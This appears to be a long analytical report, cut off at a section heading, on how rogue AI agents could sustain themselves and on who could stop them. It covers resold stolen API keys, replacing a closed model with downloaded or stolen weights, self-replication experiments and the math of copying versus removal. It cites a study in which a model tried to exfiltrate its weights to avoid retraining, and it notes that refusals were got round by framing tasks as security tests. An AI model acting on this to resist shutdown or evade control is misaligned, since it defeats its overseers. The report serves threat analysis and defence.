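Criminals who resell access build their proxies on dozens or hundreds of credentials, so they don't depend on any one key lasting. They spread requests across the keys, partly to keep any single owner's bill from rising enough to be noticed. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy that had 55 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models only weeks after those models came out. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the people behind the proxy could have downloaded the models instead, but they would then have had to find machines able to run them.

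At another proxy, Sysdig found 30 days of access on sale for $30. Four and a half days after a restart, the proxy's statistics page showed 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens. Sysdig estimates that this usage cost nearly $50,000, based on the average of input and output prices, which the owners of the stolen accounts would have had to pay.

An agent that uses few tokens would be hard to pick out in that traffic. If the scaffold that used the fewest tokens in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* repeated its test task every minute, day and night, it would account for about 5% of the tokens that passed through the proxy.

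A pool can be easier to disrupt than its number of keys suggests. About two-thirds of the tokens at this proxy went to Claude models through Amazon, and the page listed only one Amazon key. If that key had carried all the Amazon traffic, revoking it would have cut off most of the proxy's traffic until the operators replaced it.

By 2026 criminals were selling tools that run agents on stolen keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports what the security company Bitsight found when it monitored 16 underground forums from February to August. One seller offered an autonomous hacking tool that runs on the buyer's stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The seller hosts no model, so those providers run all the inference and the keyholders pay for it. Buyers can set a budget, which would also help them avoid attracting attention. The seller claimed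 1,072 findings across 199 scanned machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

Amazon has described a case closer to an agent that finds its own keys. In autumn 2026, criminals ran AI agents that stole keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents used the pooled keys to run the inference needed to look for more. Human operators directed the work, giving the agents a sequence of countries to work through and telling them to leave targets in mainland China alone. Cybernews reports that the campaign began on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. CJ Moses, on Amazon's security blog, gives those dates as the period in which Amazon captured the agents' requests, so the agents may have been active for longer.

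Amazon learned about the campaign when the agents sent requests to decoys that Amazon had disguised as services for reaching models. Those requests contained the agents' working memory, including records of earlier attacks. An agent that uses a stranger's service risks exposing its history to an unknown reader.

### Malware that carries its own keys

Some malicious programs contain an API key and call a commercial model while they run, for instance to write code that antivirus software has not seen before. Anyone who obtains a copy of the program can find the key and report it to the provider. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes such malware as fragile because it loses access to its model if the provider revokes the key.

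Malware that calls a provider's model needs an API key, so researchers at the security company SentinelOne looked for malware by searching for text formatted like one. They searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Cyber Security News says most of the files came from careless developers rather than criminals, and adds that malware may carry several keys so that it still works if one is lost.

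Researchers found MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and may be the earliest malware to rely on a provider's model. It called an API address that had closed in late 2023, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. The version they found could therefore no longer reach its model, even if its key still worked. The closure apparently disabled it by accident. Dependence on a provider is a real weakness in such malware, but its practical value to defenders remains untested. There is no evidence that anyone ever used MalTerminal in an attack, and there seems to be no documented case of a provider halting an active malware campaign by revoking the keys inside it.

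### An illustration of key turnover

If an agent receives new keys at an average rate of *a* per day and each works for *L* days on average, it holds *aL* working keys on average. Faster revocation shortens *L* and reduces the number of working keys in proportion. In an invented example, an agent that gets a key every two days (*a* = 0.5), with each lasting four days, holds two on average.

The actual number goes up and down, and the agent can't make decisions when it reaches zero. If keys arrive at random, and each arrives and fails independently of the others, the number of working keys follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. The chance of having none at a given moment is

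e^(−aL)

where e is about 2.718. The table keeps *a* at 0.5 and varies how long keys last. Its last column shows how long the agent can run, on average, from the arrival of a key when it has none until it next runs out. The formula for that is (e^(aL) − 1)/a.

| Average life of a key (*L*) | Average number of working keys (*aL*) | Chance of having none | Average run before the keys run out |
|---|---|---|---|
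| 4 days | 2 | 14% | 12.8 days |
| 2 days | 1 | 37% | 3.4 days |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 61% | 1.3 days |

Cutting the average life of a key from four days to one raises the chance that the agent has no working key at a given moment from about 14% to about 61%. It also shortens the agent's average uninterrupted run to about a tenth of what it was.

An agent can survive a gap in its supply of keys if a person or a simple program delivers them. It pauses, then resumes when the next key arrives. An agent that needs a model to find its next key can't recover this way, so how long its keys last without a gap matters most for that agent.

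Real criminals can obtain keys far faster than this. *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*, an article in the Finnish magazine ETN, reports a finding by the security company Check Point that one operation collected nearly 3,000 working keys and other credentials from over 1,700 machines in about seven weeks, or around 60 a day. If all of them gave access to models and the agent could use every one, keys would have to stop working after an average of 12 minutes for the agent to have the same 61% chance of holding none. Few owners will notice a theft that quickly, so defenders facing a supply of that size would need to automate revocation.

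### When many keys fail at once

The formula assumes that keys fail independently, which is reasonable if separate owners notice separate thefts. But a provider may discover what the stolen keys have in common and revoke them together. Suppose an agent has two keys, each with a 10% chance of failing today. The chance of losing both is 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if the same discovery would expose both. NASA's engineers would call such a discovery a common cause, and here it helps the defenders.

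Almost all the prompts in Permiso's honeypot came from a single internet address in Moldova. A provider that saw many unrelated customers' keys used from one address could investigate them together. It would have to be careful, because some legitimate chat programs let customers supply their own keys and may also send many people's requests from one address.

A sweep of this kind empties the agent's pool of keys, however many it holds, but the agent can still get new ones. In the illustration, the next key would take two days on average to arrive. If 60 arrived each day, the average wait would be 24 minutes. If the supply is large, the provider must also recognise and block the agent when it returns on an unfamiliar account, for instance by matching its pattern of behaviour instead of checking a list of keys.

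An agent may also get keys in batches, because stolen credentials often change hands in bulk. In August 2026, criminals released a free collection of data from 5,871 infected machines, and Okta found 24 API keys for AI services in it that still worked. Suppose an agent gets ten keys at a time, at random intervals averaging 20 days, and each key lasts exactly four days. It still gets an average of one key every two days, but the chance that it has no working key at a given moment is 82%, compared with 14% if the keys arrive singly at random.

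A provider can revoke only its own keys. If an agent has keys from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one company revokes its keys, the agent can still use the other two. Cutting off all its access at once would require all three companies to act on shared evidence. Some criminals are looking to avoid providers altogether. On the forums that Bitsight followed, mentions of open-weight models rose sharply in 2026, and Help Net Security reports that skilled users in particular are moving towards them.

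## What does it take for an agent to obtain and run its own weights?

An agent can get its own weights by downloading an open-weight model, copying a closed model out of its developer's systems, or training a substitute on another model's outputs.

### Getting a model

Downloading is by far the easiest way for an agent to obtain weights. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. An agent with a network connection and enough disk space could download them the same way.

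An agent that had been running on a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, would need a copy of the developer's weights file to keep the same model. The API returns only the model's output, and nobody has a practical way to work out billions of weights from text. The model can't supply them either, because a language model can't normally read its own weights (Hintze, 2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*). The agent would have to find the file on the developer's machines and copy it, as a human thief would.

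To steal its own weights, an agent must get past the developer's security and transfer a very large file without anyone stopping it. Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, but a 2.8-terabyte file would take more than six hours to send at one gigabit per second. Air and colleagues add that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure, so the agent might steal weights it can't run.

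Models have attempted exfiltration in tests. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Because the researchers had set up the opportunity, the result is evidence of what a model may try, but little evidence of whether it could get past a developer's real security.

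An agent that can't steal a closed model can still try to train a new model to imitate it. Hintze tested how much of a model's ability can be passed on this way. The parent, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-0.6B-Base with 0.6 billion parameters, generated text. The child, a network of the same design with random starting weights, learned to predict the same next tokens. After two billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. On a test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, that would put the child at about 35%.

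This took about two days on an H200, a data-centre GPU that costs $100–200 to rent for that long. More training would help, but the gains may level off. Hintze's best-fitting curve flattens at about 41% of the parent's margin, although a straight line fits the data equally well.

An agent using an API would find this harder. Hintze's child model learned from the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, which he could get because he was running the parent himself. A provider typically returns only the chosen text, perhaps with probabilities for a few alternatives, and charges for every token. The agent would probably do better to download an open-weight model and train it further on the closed model's answers. The open-weight model might pick up some of the closed model's skills, but the agent would still not have the closed model's weights.

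### How much memory a model needs

A rough estimate of the memory needed to run a model is

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

The 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 GB at two bytes each. The model therefore fits on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, such as the A100 that Air and colleagues used, with 26 GB left for working memory.

Most of the working memory holds intermediate results for the conversation so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. Suppose a model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. Each token takes up 64 × 2,048 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, so 26 GB holds about 99,000 tokens. Some newer designs need much less memory per token. An agent's conversation grows with every command it runs, so an agent with little working memory must often condense its history or start again.

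Storing each parameter in fewer bytes makes a model smaller but usually somewhat less accurate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter instead of two because Z.ai seems to serve it that way. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that this had not noticeably worsened the model's performance. At half a byte per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B would shrink to 13.5 GB and fit on a high-end gaming graphics card.

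Some of the largest open-weight models are too large for most people who might host an agent to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80 GB cards needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 1 | 122 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
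| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2,800 GB | 35 |

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The "A10B" in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B means that the model uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time. This makes the model faster but doesn't reduce the memory requirement in the table, because the next token may use a different 10 billion.

### Renting hardware or paying by the token

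Air and colleagues give the price of renting an A100 as $1–2 an hour, and of two H100s, a newer 80 GB card, as $5–8. A provider charges by the token instead, so an agent that uses few tokens pays little. A rented machine costs the same whether or not the agent is using it. The two cost the same when

tokens per hour = hourly hardware cost ÷ API price per token

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 ($0.85 per million tokens). Using the developers' advertised API prices, AISI estimated the cost for two open-weight models at $46 for GLM-5.2 ($0.46 per million) and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro (about $0.012 per million).

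The table shows how many tokens an agent would have to use before renting became cheaper. It uses the midpoint of each price range, $1.50 an hour for the A100 and $6.50 for the two H100s.

| API model | Break-even on one A100 | Break-even on two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 490 tokens a second | 2,100 tokens a second |
| GLM-5.2 | 910 tokens a second | 3,900 tokens a second |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 35,000 tokens a second | 150,000 tokens a second |

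These figures count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. An agent that resends its whole conversation at each step uses a great many tokens, though providers often charge less for the repeated part. Even so, one A100 would have to process about 42 million tokens a day to match the price of Opus. The most wasteful scaffold in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* used 2.4 million tokens on one task. Matching Opus's price would take nearly 18 repetitions of that task a day, and matching DeepSeek's would take about 1,260. An agent also spends much of its time waiting for commands to finish, and it still pays for the idle card.

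This comparison makes the rented machine look better than it is, because a model that fits on one A100 is weaker than Opus 4.6. An agent that pays its own bills would therefore usually save money by staying with a provider, unless it has a lot of work to do. If it rented a machine instead, it would be paying extra for a model that no provider can switch off.

Renting an A100 for 30 days costs $720–1,440, and renting two H100s costs $3,600–5,760. At the H100 price, the 35 cards needed to run Kimi K3 would cost roughly $63,000–101,000, which an agent would have to earn or persuade somebody to pay. If the agent hijacks a machine, the owner pays, so the agent doesn't need to break even, but it does need to find a machine with suitable hardware and break into it.

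### Palisade Research's experiment

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the most complete test of this in May 2026. Without human help, their agents had to break into web servers that each had a single security flaw and install a working model there. The researchers tracked each run through eight milestones and counted it as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The table gives the number of runs that reached each milestone, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

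| Milestone | Qwen3.6-27B (48 runs) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (47 runs) | Claude Opus 4.6 (36 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the web application | 48 | 45 | 35 |
| Obtained a login | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Logged in to the server | 28 | 31 | 35 |
| Gained full control of the server | 28 | 30 | 35 |
| Found the model files to copy | 27 | 12 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 27 | 9 | 35 |
| Started a model server | 16 | 9 | 34 |
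| Got the copy to answer | 16 | 9 | 29 |
| **Success rate** | **33%** | **19%** | **81%** |

The models failed at different points. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control of the target slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B, but then usually failed to copy itself. The open-weight agents had to launch a second agent to do the copying so that the first would not fill its context window. That second agent never started in half of the 30 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had full control. Qwen3.6-27B nearly always launched the second agent but often failed to start the model server.

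It's not clear that the smaller model is better at this, because there were so few runs and the two models used different scaffolds. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 22–47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 10–33% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than either, but it could not copy itself. Like GPT-5.4, it installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which had succeeded at the same task in only 19% of its own runs. Even if an agent that continues on another model counts as the same agent, this one would have become much worse at replicating.

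The closed models improved quickly from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but copied the weights in only eight. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its runs.

Leaving out refusals greatly raises the success rate for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 requests, and its success rate is only 7% when refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82, and its rate falls to 15%. Refusals matter less for an open-weight model because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. The researchers could often avoid refusals by describing the task as a security competition or a safety test.

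### Copies that make copies

An agent spreads only if its copies can replicate too. Air and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to the agent on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and scaffold, passed on the prompt and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

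That was one demonstration, so it doesn't provide a success rate. In experiments on simulated machines, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, excluding refusals. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 900 would get through all three targets.

A real agent could try again after a failure. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, as with Qwen3.6-27B, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 87% chance of at least one working copy. The agent could fail many times before anyone noticed, or it could be caught at the first failure.

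### Why real servers would be harder

The researchers named the target server in the prompt and gave the server GPUs with enough memory, so the agent didn't have to search the internet for one it could both break into and use. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because only a small share of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. That share is growing, and capable models are getting smaller.

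The targets were also easy. None had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally use, and each stored a login where the web application could reach it, which is rare in practice. An agent that broke into a real website would usually need several more steps to control the machine hosting it.

However, the researchers didn't train the models for replication or adapt the scaffolds to them. Somebody who wanted to release such an agent could do both. The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B may therefore be too low for that model on these targets and still much too high for ordinary servers.

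Replication is easier when the agent is given access to the target machine. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B, an older model of similar size to Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 70% of attempts when it did not have to break in. An agent with money could get similar access by renting a machine. It would not need to find a vulnerable server, but it would have to open an account and pay.

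AISI's benchmark RepliBench covers this route. It breaks replication down into tasks that include passing an identity check for a financial service and buying computing from a cloud company. The rise in models' scores from 5% to 60%, reported in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, was on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The top-scoring models were best at obtaining money and computing but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it.

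An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks can have a much lower chance of replicating. If replication took four independent stages and the agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI's tasks are also simpler than the real actions, and the agent didn't have to avoid detection. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world, or would try to.

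The Palisade results suggest that installation has become less of an obstacle since then. Claude Opus 4.6 started a working copy in 29 of the 35 runs in which it controlled the server. Newer models or an easier test may explain the difference. Palisade did not test whether a copy could stay on a machine after the machine's owner started looking for it, so the best evidence on that point is still AISI's finding that models are weak at keeping access.

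### What an agent loses by leaving a closed model

An agent that moves from a leading closed model to an open-weight one becomes less capable. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was slightly smaller, at three months and 7 points.

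Skill at hacking matters more to an agent that has to take over machines. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. One of these simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

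A more recent estimate is at the upper end of that range. In an October 2026 analysis listed in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer.

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that open-weight models may score lower than they should, because people often test them through outside companies that may run them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 itself, and still found the model's overall abilities similar to those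 of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

The loss also depends heavily on the task. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, against 78.0% for GPT-5.5. An agent's work is more like the second test than the first. Even so, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for, so an agent could presumably earn some money with them.

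All these estimates concern the best open-weight models, which need a lot of hardware. An agent with a single GPU has to use a weaker model. On Epoch AI's index, the hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025 and 13 points below GPT-5.5. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on one A100, and it failed to replicate in all 25 attempts. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has the same number of parameters and replicated in 4 of 31 attempts.

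If GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, it might come close to Opus's 81% success rate while installing its own weights, but nobody seems to have tested this. It would have far fewer machines to choose from than Qwen3.6-27B, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of the most powerful GPUs available, while Qwen3.6-27B needs a single A100.

For some tasks, an agent may lose less capability by moving to an open-weight model than the benchmarks suggest. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the providers' outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on, and a provider may block an agent that uses them to attack a server. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software.

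## Who can stop an agent that runs its own weights?

An agent that runs its own weights has no model provider, so nobody can stop it by revoking an API key or closing an account. The model's developer also can't make that copy safer later. When Anthropic learned in June 2026 of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, it could add a classifier that applied to every later request. A developer that finds a similar problem in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but this won't change the copies that people and agents already have.

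The number of parties who must act also grows as the agent spreads to machines with different owners. Suppose ten copies run on machines belonging to ten different owners, and any one copy can carry on alone. If only the owners can intervene, all ten must act to stop the agent. If the ten copies instead called one provider's model, that provider alone could stop them. Stopping the agent is easier when several copies share a cloud company, a network or a country, because one decision can then stop more than one copy.

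### Who can still act

| Who | What they must detect | How far their power reaches | Legal authority they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's owner | A model server or a large file transfer that nobody authorised | The owner's own machines | None beyond ownership |
| Cloud company | An account or machine that breaks its terms | Every machine it rents out, in any country | Usually just its contract with the customer |
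| Network operator | Suspicious traffic at a particular address | Its own customers' connections | Its contract, or a government order |
| Payment service | An account or payment connected with the agent | Money that passes through its own system | Its contract, a legal duty or an order |
| Police and courts | Enough evidence to identify a machine or account and justify an order | Usually one country, unless others help | A statute, and usually a warrant or court order |

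The owner of a hijacked machine can turn it off without asking anyone, but has to notice the agent first. Air and colleagues list signs an owner could look for: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-server processes and network scanning. However, their agents copied the weights in four different ways and set up each copy with different folders and start-up scripts, so an owner can't search for one fixed pattern. Owners are more likely to notice the signs on machines that aren't used for AI work, because companies that work with AI move large models and start model servers all the time.

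If the agent rents its machine, the cloud company owns it, and the rental itself leaves no victim with a reason to complain. The company can see how hard the GPUs are working and how much data goes in and out, but running a language model is one of the most common reasons to rent a GPU, so neither figure is suspicious in itself. The company is more likely to act when somebody else reports an attack from one of its addresses. It can then suspend every machine on the account.

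The copying experiment by Air and colleagues shows how an agent could spread this risk across companies. Its four machines came from three cloud companies, one of which supplied both the American and the Finnish machine. The companies could have stopped every copy only if all three had acted. The researchers could also stop all four copies themselves because they controlled the machines, but a rogue agent that rented its own machines would have no such operator.

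A network operator can disconnect a machine, but this contains only the copy running on it. That copy can still use its model and anything else on the machine, and it may resume its outside activity if it finds another connection. By contrast, a copy that depends on a provider can't make another decision until it gets back online. Most traffic is encrypted, so operators can generally see the addresses and the amount of traffic but not the contents. A transfer of 119 gigabytes of weights would look odd from a home connection but not between data centres.

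Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that internet providers could look for the data transfers that occur when somebody trains one model across many sites, but adds that a competent adversary might be able to disguise them. An agent could probably disguise the copying of weights too, for instance by sending them slowly.

Payment services can cut off an agent's money, which stops its rented machines when the time it has paid for runs out, but this doesn't affect machines it has hijacked. An agent without a legal identity may prefer cryptocurrency. Some cryptocurrencies, called stablecoins, aim to keep a fixed value against an ordinary currency. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with four US banking regulators, would make stablecoin issuers identify their customers. The comment period ended on 21 August 2026. Even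 if the rule takes effect, an agent that receives stablecoins as payment for its work might never deal with the issuer directly.

Police and courts can compel any of these companies to act, and can sometimes act on a machine themselves. In April 2021, the US Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to delete attackers' backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft email servers in the United States. A court in one country can't normally authorise this in another, so stopping an agent with copies in five countries may require five sets of proceedings.

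Governments also need to know who or what is behind an attack before they choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. The research organisation RAND, which ran the exercise, didn't tell them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, about a week later in game time. Real investigators would have to rule out human attackers, which could take more or less time than that.

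### Identity checks for cloud customers

The United States appears to have no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. A January 2024 Commerce Department proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required US companies that rent out computing, and their foreign resellers, to identify their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

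The proposal would also have let officials bar cloud companies from serving certain foreign people or countries, or set conditions on the service. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes these "special measures," which would have relied on the president's emergency economic powers.

An agent could use a stolen identity to pass such a check, just as it could with a model provider's check, and an agent running on a hijacked machine would not need an account. The check might be more useful afterwards, when the cloud company could look for other accounts under the same name and police would have somebody to question.

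A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to serve certain customers on a large scale. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

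This rule does involve some checking of customers, because suppliers have to ask data centres whom they serve. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't answer, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

But the rule would almost never apply to a single agent. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia lists the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals around 760 H100s. Even the 35 cards that might hold Kimi K3 would come to less than 5% of the threshold, and most agents would need only one or two cards.

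The rule may also change. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and its legal authority to make the rule is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought its existing powers were not enough.

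The same rule removes an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The removal changes little in practice, because the government had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider set of rules that included the control.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

An owner can't remove a copy before noticing it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the intrusions the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases in which North Korean IT workers had infiltrated a company. In 52% of all investigations, the organisation found the first evidence itself, and in the rest the first sign came from outside.

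At the 30 to 60 minutes per copy that Air and colleagues measured, an agent that copied itself back to back for 14 days would make between 336 and 672 copies before the median owner noticed the first intrusion. (Air and colleagues themselves compare their copying times with a median of 10 days, which comes from Mandiant's 2024 edition.)

Mandiant's figures mostly describe human intruders. An agent with its own weights might be easier to notice because it has to keep expensive GPUs busy, and an owner whose own jobs slow down may investigate within hours. But it might last longer than 14 days on a server that the owner rarely checks. Nobody seems to have measured how long AI agents go unnoticed.

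The median is longer partly because some intruders hide in routers and similar devices at the edge of a network, which Mandiant (2026) says typically lack standard monitoring. An agent couldn't run its weights there, because these devices have very little storage and no suitable GPU. But it could leave a small backdoor on a router and use it to return after the owner had cleaned the GPU server. Kutscher describes one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, which routinely survives clean-ups and has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Organisations often keep their logs for only 90 days, so by then the owner may be unable to find out how the intruder first got in.

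### The race between copying and removal

A birth-death process is a standard model of a population whose members multiply and die at random. Suppose each copy of an agent makes new copies at an average rate of *s* per day, defenders remove each copy at an average rate of *d* per day, and what happens to one copy does not affect the others.

Let *q* be the probability that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out, meaning that the copy and all its descendants disappear. The first thing to happen to this copy is either removal, with probability *d*/(*s* + *d*), or replication, with probability *s*/(*s* + *d*). After removal, the line is over. After replication there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². So

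q = d/(s + d) + [s/(s + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*s*, and the smaller one is correct. If *s* is less than or equal to *d*, the smaller solution is 1, so the line dies out with certainty. If *s* is greater than *d*, the line dies out with probability *d*/*s*. A population of *n* copies disappears only if all *n* lines do, and the probability of that is

(d/s)ⁿ

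| Copying rate compared with removal rate | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Chance that all ten copies' lines die out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal or lower | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 times | 80% | 11% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 1.7% |
| 2 times | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 times | 25% | 0.0001% |

If an agent copies itself twice as fast as defenders remove copies, the defenders have an even chance of eliminating it when there is one copy and about one chance in a thousand when there are ten. Finding the first copy early therefore matters a great deal. Once there are many copies, defenders can't rely on luck and have to bring the copying rate down to the removal rate or below. If the two rates are exactly equal, the population is certain to disappear eventually, but the average time this takes is infinite because a few populations last extremely long.

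Mandiant's median gives a rough idea of how fast an agent would have to spread. If defenders removed each copy as soon as they noticed it, and half of the copies lasted longer than 14 days, the removal rate *d* in this model would be about 0.05 a day, and a copy would last 20 days on average. The population could then grow if each copy made more than one successor every 20 days. If each made one about every ten days, *s* would be twice *d*, and the population would double every 14 days on average. Ten copies would become about 860 in 90 days.

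This is far slower than one copy an hour because copying time is only part of what determines how fast an agent spreads. If a population doubled every hour and nobody removed any copies, a single copy would become 17 billion in 34 hours, far more than the number of suitable machines. The copying rate *s* has to include the time an agent loses on failed attempts and the time it spends searching for usable servers, which is the likely bottleneck according to Air and colleagues. An agent that searched for three weeks and copied itself in an hour would have an *s* just below 0.05 a day. At Mandiant's median, its copies would eventually die out, and cutting the copying time from 60 minutes to 30 would make hardly any difference.

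An agent would presumably take over the easiest machines first, so the rate *s* would fall as the agent ran out of them. The rate *d* would probably rise as owners learned what to look for. If owners cut the median time to removal from 14 days to one, each copy would need to make a successor about every day and a half for the population to grow.

### When one decision removes many copies

Like the formula for stolen keys, the model assumes that each copy is removed independently of the others. That is reasonable if each copy runs on a different owner's machine, but not if one cloud company hosts them all, because the company may notice one copy and shut them all down at once.

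Suppose that ten copies rent machines from the same company, which has a 20% chance of discovering and closing all their accounts this month. If *s* is twice *d*, the formula gives the population about a 0.1% chance of dying out, but the true chance is at least 20%. An agent could reduce this risk by spreading its copies among several companies, but it would then have to pass each company's checks.

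If the copies all get into servers through the same flaw, a software company that fixes it lowers *s* for the whole population as owners install the update, but the fix doesn't remove copies that are already running. If the copies download their weights from Hugging Face, the repository can remove the model. Any copy that already has the weights can still send them to the next machine, though, so removing the download wouldn't have the same effect as withdrawing a hosted model.

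### The last resorts in RAND's study

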